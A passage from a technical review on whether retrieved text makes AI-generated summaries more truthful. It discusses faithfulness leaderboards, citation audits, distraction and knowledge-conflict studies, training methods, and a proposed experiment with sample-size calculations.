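1. They took news articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum and matched them with topics or other texts to create most of the scenarios. For contradictions, GPT-4 Turbo changed numbers, dates or facts in a copy of an article.
2. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a conversation between a user and an assistant for each case. It inserted markers to show each decision, such as whether the document was relevant or conflicted with the user's text.
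3. The researchers converted the markers into ordinary sentences, because Mistral had difficulty learning what the markers meant.
4. They trained Mistral to give the assistant's response y a high probability, log p(y | x), where x is the instruction together with the retrieved text.

SummRAG processes several documents one at a time, keeping a running summary and a count of the documents left, so each step depends only on the running summary and the next document. Its ROUGE-1 score was 0.40 with five relevant documents and still 0.40 with five irrelevant ones added. Putting all the documents into one prompt, with an instruction to ignore irrelevant material, scored 0.40 without the irrelevant documents and 0.35 with them. However, if a later document contradicts an earlier one, SummRAG no longer has the earlier document and can't check which is better supported.

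In one example, a user asked about the American stock market and the search returned a text about Amazon's shares. Before training, Mistral summarised the text as if it answered the question. After training, it responded that the text covered only Amazon. This is an improvement because the user learns that the search failed.

The scores deserve less weight because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training conversations and reference summaries and also judged the responses. The researchers also made the test cases in the same way as the training data. SummRAG's results therefore partly measure how well it learned to imitate GPT-4 Turbo. The study doesn't measure faithfulness. Detecting a conflict also doesn't establish which text is right, and real conflicts are often subtler than an altered date. For example, two reports may give different death tolls because they were written on different days.

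### What faithfulness leaderboards test

Leaderboards provide newer figures, but they measure only how closely a model keeps to a text it has been given. Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, built their leaderboard partly on FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with summaries by ten models from 2024 or earlier. Human annotators marked unsupported or contradictory statements. By majority label, 396 of the 750 summaries (53%) contained an unwanted hallucination, 84 had only additions that the annotators considered benign, 67 were questionable and 203 were consistent with the article. The 53% isn't a typical error rate, because the dataset's creators chose articles on which automatic detectors disagreed.

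Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge to test newer models on these articles. It gives a judge model other summaries of the same article, with their human annotations, before the judge assesses a new summary. With OpenAI's o3-mini as judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% for the best detector without such examples. It still missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones.

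FaithJudge's ranking of ten models was also closer to the human ranking than that of Vectara's older leaderboard. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge ordered 6 differently from the human annotations, while the older leaderboard ordered 16 differently. But FaithJudge works only on articles for which people have already annotated several summaries, so it can't check the answer to a new search.

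The FaithJudge leaderboard combines results from two sets of article summaries, question answering, and a task in which the model describes a business from structured data. The last column below covers only the summaries and was calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Hallucination rate, all four tests | Hallucination rate, summaries only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental version) | 7.6% | 14.4% |
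| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 14.0% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% | 22.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4% | 23.0% |

The overall ranking is a poor guide to summarisation alone. Llama 3.1 8B came last mainly because it failed 77 of the 150 business descriptions, but it did slightly better than Llama 4 Maverick on summaries. The hallucination rates are also higher than they would be on ordinary articles, because the test uses only the difficult FaithBench articles and other sources on which at least one earlier model had hallucinated.

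Later in the year, the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) listed Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.26% over all four tests, GPT-4.1 at 11.94% and Grok 3 at 15.26%. Stronger models have not been consistently more faithful since then. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, did poorly in Vectara's ranking, and the leading models of 2026 still add unsupported claims.

The FACTS benchmarks (Google DeepMind, 2025) test how well models use a supplied document separately from how well they use a search engine. Gemini 3 Pro came first overall, with 68.8%. It scored 83.8% on questions that required searching, about 20 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it scored lower than the older model on the grounding test, where the answer has to come from a supplied document (69.0% compared with 74.2%). A newer model can therefore be much better at finding information but somewhat worse at keeping to a document.

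Vectara's leaderboard requires models to use only the supplied passage, so it doesn't test whether the passage itself is true. If the passage contains a false date, a model that repeats it passes, while one that corrects it should be marked as hallucinating. The test also has no user question, so it can't measure whether the passage was relevant or whether a search would have missed something important.

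A model can also improve its score without summarising well. Vectara lets models decline to summarise a passage and leaves those cases out of the hallucination rate, so it also publishes an answer rate. Tamber and colleagues concede that a system that copied the whole article would avoid hallucinations. In the vitamin D example, the top model on a leaderboard might be the one that copies the supplement company's page most exactly.

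### Do the citations support the sentences?

Many search tools attach a citation to each sentence so that readers can check it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the citations in answers from four early tools, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision).

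Those results date from 2023, and the tools have changed since. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent but very small test in a social science search engine. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout each summarised the top five results for ten queries. They were prompted to mention every result, cite its number and add no outside information. Three raters compared the summaries with the catalogue entries and agreed on a label for each.

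GPT-4o mini's summaries were fully correct for 5 of the 10 queries, partly correct for 4 and incorrect for 1. Llama's were fully correct for 2 and partly correct for 8. Llama's most common fault was giving a wrong or invented study number, which happened in four cases. A wrong number can do more harm than a missing one because it may send the reader to a different study that seems to be the source.

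GPT-4o mini made no errors of that kind, but it sometimes guessed at how a result related to the query. In one summary it said that a study "may provide contextual insights", which nothing in the catalogue entry supported. The raters blamed the prompt's instruction to relate the results to the query. When a search returns something irrelevant, such an instruction encourages the model to invent a connection. SummRAG's training is meant to discourage this.

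Ten queries are too few to establish an error rate, and neither model was among the strongest available in 2026. The test also covered only catalogue information, so a summary could pass even if the catalogue entry misdescribed the study. Accurate citations have the same limit, because a link to the supplement company's page fully supports a sentence that repeats the company's claim, even if the claim is false.

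### What journalists found in news answers

An audit can check whether an answer is correct as well as checking its citations. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, reports a large audit of this kind. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. They assessed about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

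They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common and affected 31%. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. ChatGPT, for example, named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025.

An answer could count towards the 45% for a sourcing or context problem alone, so the figure is not the share of answers that were false. The judges worked for news organisations, which have an interest in how AI companies use their reporting. But they knew the subject and could mark down an out-of-date answer even if it matched an old article, which a faithfulness metric can't do if it compares the answer only with that article.

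Gemini did worst in the audit, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. In the same year, Gemini models had the lowest hallucination rates on the FaithJudge leaderboard. The two results are compatible because models tested for the leaderboard are given the source text, whereas a news assistant also has to choose its sources and attribute claims to them correctly.

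### Checkable evidence or borrowed authority

The best argument for search is that readers can check a summary against its sources. Giorgi and colleagues point out that a model working from memory can't summarise events after its training or show where its claims came from. With search, operators can add new documents without retraining the model, and a reader who doubts a claim about vitamin D can open the source and might find that it comes from a company selling supplements.

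That advantage depends on readers following the links. Schott and colleagues review several studies in which people who used AI search tools visited fewer sources and often didn't verify fluent answers. In one study, 21 expert users consulted far fewer sources with an AI answer engine than with a traditional search engine. In another, people became less accurate when the model gave wrong facts on deliberately difficult questions. For readers who don't check, a row of citations may make a poor source look more reliable than it would in an ordinary list of results, where they would see its name and choose whether to open it.

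The evidence on reading habits is mixed, however. An eye-tracking study in the same review found that Google's AI overviews attracted attention but didn't change how often people clicked on results. In Schott and colleagues' own experiment, 30 people searched with and without AI summaries. They rarely expanded the summaries and clicked on slightly fewer results when the summaries were there. They also tended to report more confidence in their decisions with the summaries, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People looking for research data have to open the sources anyway, so they may be less likely to rely on a summary than people who only want a quick answer.

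Search therefore makes false claims easier to trace, but it makes them rarer only if the collection is good. A hospital that restricts its search to current clinical guidelines keeps most supplement companies and outdated reviews out of the model's input. On the open web, showing the publisher and date beside each citation would help readers notice such sources, but not the seven trials that the search missed.

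## What decides whether retrieved text makes a summary more truthful?

The quality of the collection only partly determines whether retrieval makes a summary more truthful. A true passage may only repeat information the model already had, and a long one may draw the model's attention away from the source. The passage, the source and the model's training data may conflict, and the model may have learned to imitate human summaries, including their unsupported details. In 2025 and 2026 researchers tested several of these causes separately, but mostly on question answering, where each question usually has one right answer. A summary makes many claims, so the results suggest how a summariser might behave but don't measure it.

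### Facts that neither the source nor the model supplies

Retrieval can help most when a summary needs a fact that is missing from both the source and the model's training. Models often already know facts that the source omits. Even T5 restored most of the places that XSum articles leave out without any retrieved facts, and larger models probably already know many medical definitions.

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tests how far models can rely on memory when the subject is familiar. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 25 famous books, five times from the full text and five times from only the title and author. The same two models then judged which summary in each pair was more complete. On average, they favoured the summaries written from the full text, whichever model wrote or judged them. But they usually favoured the summaries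 from memory for *Ulysses*, and they rated Gemini's summaries of *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* from memory above nearly all those it wrote from the text.

The judges compared the summaries for completeness, so an invented scene could have counted in a summary's favour. The books are so famous that the models must have seen many summaries of them in training. What models learned in training is much less likely to be enough for a summary about a village in the Fens or a rare genetic disorder.

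### Passages that don't contain the answer

A search can return a passage on the right subject that still lacks the necessary fact. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. By this definition, a record of a doctor stopping Coumadin can be sufficient to answer whether the patient takes it, even if a later entry makes the answer wrong.

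Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024 on three sets of questions. Even when the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question, the models usually gave more wrong answers than refusals. When it was insufficient, the strongest models were still right 35% to 62% of the time. The researchers attribute this mostly to what the models had learned in training.

Retrieval improved accuracy overall, but it also made the models decline fewer questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. In a lay summary, leaving out an explanation is the equivalent of declining. If retrieval has the same effect there, a passage that merely mentions N-glycosylation could lead the model to explain the term wrongly when it would otherwise have left it unexplained.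 The study covered only question answering, and its limitations section lists summarisation as a task where models may behave differently.

### Passages that look like the answer

Some irrelevant passages do more damage than others. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave models a question with an irrelevant passage and told them to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. They define the passage's distracting effect as

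DE = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

A passage that almost always tempts the model into answering scores close to 1.

The researchers then put irrelevant passages next to the right one. With only the right passage, Llama 3.3 70B answered 81.1% of questions correctly. A weak distractor (score below 0.2) lowered this to 80.1%, and a hard one (score above 0.8) lowered it to 75.2%. Across seven models, hard distractors lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points.

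One test question was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The relevant passage gave the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*, while a distractor passage mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* only as a popular misconception. The small model Falcon-3-3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Ordinary search results would probably reduce accuracy less, because a language model had written this distractor to mislead and the researchers selected hard distractors for their effect.

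Better search doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Amiraz and colleagues added a reranker, the irrelevant passages that remained near the top of the list were more distracting than before. An irrelevant passage that closely resembles a relevant one tends to mislead both the search system and the question-answering model, which is closely related to the summariser.

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from the effect of a longer input. Three models answered 270 questions about long documents. The models received either the source alone or the source mixed with two or four other documents, which were on the same subject or chosen at random. The table gives the share of correct answers with four added documents.

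| Model | Source alone | Four documents on the same subject | Four random documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

For GPT-5 mini, documents on the same subject did more harm than random ones, and the difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues combined the results for two and four documents. Neither kind did much harm to Gemini's results. With four documents, the same-subject inputs were about 6% longer than the random ones. Each model answered each question only once, so gaps of two or three points may be noise.

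These models had to work out which document held the answer, whereas the source is normally identified for a summariser, so distraction should do less harm in summarisation. But a system that summarises for lay readers is supposed to use the added passages, so it can't ignore everything outside the source. The closest evidence on summaries is Giorgi and colleagues' finding that irrelevant documents lowered ROUGE more than missing ones did, but this doesn't show whether the summaries became less truthful.

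### Less use of the source

Retrieved text can also displace the source. In older systems such as REINA, exemplars took the place of source text. Current models have room for both, but they may still use the source less when given retrieved text.

Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, gave six models up to 50 short factual statements from a Wikipedia article and asked them to write about its topic. With longer inputs, the statements supported about 70% to 75% of what most of the models wrote in English, but only about 55% for the reasoning models o3 and Qwen3 235B. The request didn't prohibit outside knowledge, so the unsupported text isn't necessarily wrong. The models used the first quarter of the input most and the last quarter least. Shuffling the statements changed this pattern only slightly, so articles opening with their most important facts doesn't fully explain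 it.

If summarisers behave in the same way, a system that puts retrieved passages before the source will include less of the source in its summary. Putting the source first would be a simple precaution, although this experiment didn't test this. Tao and colleagues found that the models used the input more evenly when told to rely only on the supplied text and to draw on all parts of it. They also report that this kind of prompt reduced hallucination in a case study of multi-document summarisation.

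The length of the summary may matter more than the length of the input. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), which tested summarisation directly, found that faithfulness usually fell towards the end of a summary. The fall was similar whether the source had about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens, but became steeper as the summary got longer. Retrieved background could therefore reduce faithfulness just by making the summary longer, even if the model handles the extra input well.

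### When the passage, the source and memory disagree

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) uses an existing classification that divides conflicts into those between the supplied text and the model's memory, those between two supplied texts, and those within the model's memory. All three can occur in summarisation with retrieval. For example, the paper being summarised may report 12 deaths, a retrieved article may report 15, and the model's memory may contain 20. A summary has to use the paper's figure to be faithful, and whichever figure is true to be factual.

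Earlier studies of question answering seem to disagree about how often models follow a passage that conflicts with their memory. When researchers swapped a name in a passage, models kept the remembered answer 47% of the time. In another study, models given fluent passages written to support a false answer gave that answer 96% of the time. With 50 to 100 passages, models relied on memory in under 3.6% of cases. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* attributes these differences to the quality and amount of evidence. This is plausible, since a passage with one swapped name may contradict itself elsewhere.

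The effect of retrieved text also depends on the task. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, first tested what information each model had in memory, then gave it passages that agreed or disagreed with that information. Disagreement made little difference when the task was to copy an answer from the passage. But when the task was to ignore the passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

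GPT-5.2 also made the opposite mistake. When told to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted the model's belief than if the passage agreed with that belief. All of these results come from question answering. A summary that stays close to the source's wording resembles the copying task, while one that combines the source with background information is probably more like the tasks where conflict hurt performance.

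In open-ended writing, which is closer to summarisation, models mostly followed false text. When Tao and colleagues made the supplied statements false by replacing names throughout, the share of GPT-4o's output that the statements supported fell only from 72.1% to 69.4%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 76.3% to 65.0%. A summariser that receives a false passage will therefore probably repeat much of it.

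*ACoRN* (2025) tested summarisation indirectly, by having one model summarise retrieved documents for a given question and another answer the question from that summary. Documents with factual errors affected the answers more than irrelevant documents did. This fits the other results, because a document with factual errors offers a wrong answer to the question, while an irrelevant one may offer none.

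Forcing a model to follow its input would reduce one kind of error but increase another. According to *FaithfulRAG* (2025), methods that do this suppress the model's own knowledge and make it more likely to misinterpret the text. If a retrieved passage is false, that knowledge may be the only thing that conflicts with it, so suppressing it would also remove a possible safeguard.

### What training rewards

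Training a model to resemble reference summaries doesn't necessarily make it more truthful, as Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) show in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. They had models write pairs of similar summaries, scored each summary with SummaC and a measure of similarity to the source, and kept only the pairs in which both metrics scored the same summary higher. They then trained the models to make that summary more probable than the other.

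For BART on XSum, AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6, while ROUGE-L, which rewards shared word sequences, fell from 36.4 to 33.9. The AlignScore gain may not all come from better accuracy. Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain its preferences between summaries and found that their models tended to leave out detail, which reduces the chance of error.

In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models using the words that GPT-4o had marked as unfaithful. One of their methods, unlikelihood training, adds a loss of −log(1 − p) for each marked word, where p is the probability the model gives it. The loss is 2.30 at p = 0.9 but only 0.11 at p = 0.1, so it most heavily penalises the unfaithful words the model was most likely to produce. Another method trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another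 on unfaithful ones, then adds the first copy's change in weights to the original model and subtracts the second's.

The subtraction method worked best for Llama 3.1 8B on average, but it didn't prevent obvious mistakes. In one dialogue, Pam needs someone to collect balloons, and Robert asks her to text him the shop's address. In the summary generated by a model trained with this method, Pam wanted help with shopping, cooking and cleaning, and had provided the address.

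Consensus decoding changes how the system selects a summary and needs no further training. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, generated 16 candidate summaries and compared each with 64 others sampled from the same model. The system selects the candidate with the highest

score = 0.75 · (agreement with the other summaries) + 0.25 · (consistency with the source)

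after putting both parts on the same scale. This can remove an occasional invention. However, if a model puts the Plasgran fire in Oxfordshire in most of its samples, agreement will favour the wrong county.

The table compares the gains. FIZZ, like AlignScore, is an automatic measure of consistency with the source.

| Method | Models and data | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span-level fine-tuning (subtraction) | Llama 3.1 8B, XSum | AlignScore | 90.6 | 93.5 |
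| Preference learning | Llama 3.2 3B, XSum | AlignScore | 86.1 | 88.7 |
| Preference learning | BART, XSum | AlignScore | 61.9 | 86.6 |
| Consensus decoding | Three older models, CNN/DailyMail | FIZZ | 39.4 | 52.4 |
| Consensus decoding | BART, CNN/DailyMail | Human rating of factuality, 1 to 5 | 4.79 | 4.87 |

Both training methods raised a Llama 3 model's score on XSum by about three points, a much smaller gain than preference learning produced for BART. Huang and colleagues did no human evaluation, and one of their other metrics used GPT-4o, which had also labelled the training data.

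Consensus decoding had a large effect on FIZZ scores but almost none on human ratings. Two other versions were rated 4.77 and 4.74, slightly below ordinary decoding. The two rows are not directly comparable, because Soetedjo and colleagues used a different sampling method to generate the summaries for human raters. With that method, consensus decoding lowered the average FIZZ score from 68.4 to 65.9. The raters, who were crowdworkers, gave the human-written references the lowest factuality rating, 4.57.

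None of these methods can supply a missing fact. The two training methods reward agreement with the source, so they would probably also teach a model to leave out Cambridgeshire. They therefore suit a witness statement better than a lay summary.

### How good the search has to be

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how several of these causes combine. Suppose a background claim is wrong with probability e₀ without retrieval, e₁ with a useful passage and e₂ with an unhelpful one. If the search returns a useful passage with probability r, retrieval reduces errors when

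r · e₁ + (1 − r) · e₂ < e₀

Rearranging this gives the minimum success rate for the search:

r > (e₂ − e₀) / (e₂ − e₁)

With e₀ = 0.20, e₁ = 0.05 and e₂ = 0.30, retrieval reduces errors only if r, the share of searches that succeed, exceeds 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4. If 80% of searches succeed, the error rate falls from 20% to 10%, but if only 20% succeed, it rises to 25%. The table shows how the threshold moves when one number changes.

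| Case | e₀ | e₁ | e₂ | Retrieval helps if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| The model already knows more | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| The model makes poorer use of good passages | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Bad passages mislead the model less | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The second row may help explain why retrieval gains can shrink as models improve. The more a model knows, the more often the search has to succeed for retrieval to help. But a stronger model may also be harder to mislead, which would lower the required success rate. Reranking can help or hurt because it finds more useful passages (a higher r) but makes the remaining bad ones more distracting (a higher e₂).

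The model covers only background claims, so it leaves out any errors that the retrieved text causes in claims about the source. Suppose a summary has eight claims from the source and two from background. Cutting the background error rate from 20% to 10% prevents 0.2 false claims per summary on average. That benefit is cancelled if the added text makes the summariser misstate the source more often and raises the error rate of the other eight claims by 2.5 percentage points.

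Retrieval can also change how much background the model includes. If the model adds more, a summary can contain more false claims even when each claim is more likely to be true. For example, one background claim with a 20% error rate produces 0.2 false claims per summary on average, while three with a 10% error rate produce 0.3.

### An experiment to separate truth from fluency

Comparing a summariser with and without retrieval can't show which of these causes is responsible. Apparent gains have also occurred without relevant retrieved text. Random words accounted for most of Dong and colleagues' ROUGE improvement, random exemplars raised RetrievalSum's score, and Rosati matched his retrieval gain by including more of the paper. A better experiment would summarise the same documents under seven conditions.

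| Text added to the source | What it tests |
|---|---|
| None | The starting point |
| More text from the source document | Whether the space would be better spent on the source |
| Random text | The effect of a longer input |
| Irrelevant passages on the same subject | Distraction |
| Retrieved passages | The system as people would use it |
| Oracle passages | The most that better search could achieve |
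| Deliberately false passages | Whether the model repeats retrieved errors |

Every addition should have the same number of tokens, and the main source text, instructions and maximum summary length should stay the same. The second condition needs a document longer than the part that every summary starts from. Repeating a short source wouldn't be a neutral substitute, because Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage made models rely on it more.

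Raters who don't know the condition should score every claim for both faithfulness and factuality, and should judge factuality against evidence the summariser never saw. Other readers could rate fluency separately. The researchers should also report the number of false claims in each summary and the important points it omits.

If retrieval makes summaries more truthful, retrieved passages should improve factuality more than random or irrelevant ones do, and oracle passages should improve it most. If all these passages improve fluency equally but leave factuality unchanged, their content isn't responsible for the improvement. If adding false passages doesn't lower factuality, the model is either not using the passages or filtering out the false ones. Comparing the results with those for oracle passages would help to show which.

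A language model would be a risky judge for the condition with false passages. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes marked an answer wrong because it contradicted GPT-4o's own knowledge, even when the answer matched the passage as instructed. In one case the passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and GPT-4o rejected an answer that repeated this accurately. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

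### How many claims it would need

Small improvements in truthfulness take a lot of data to detect. Suppose retrieval lowers the share of false claims from 10% to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the number of claims needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.08, this gives 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 claims. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would require only about 430.

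The formula assumes that claims are independent, but one misreading of a paper may cause several related errors in a summary. If each summary has m claims and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the required number of claims is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten claims per summary and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9, which raises the requirement to about 6,100 claims from 610 summaries. All seven conditions would need about 43,000 claims in total, and correcting for multiple comparisons would add more.

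Using the same source documents in every condition would reduce the number of claims needed, because researchers could compare error rates document by document. Even so, a human evaluation as small as Goldsack and colleagues' couldn't reliably detect a two-point change. A team with a limited budget could start with three conditions: no added text, irrelevant passages on the same subject, and retrieved passages. At 6,100 claims per condition, the total would be about 18,300.
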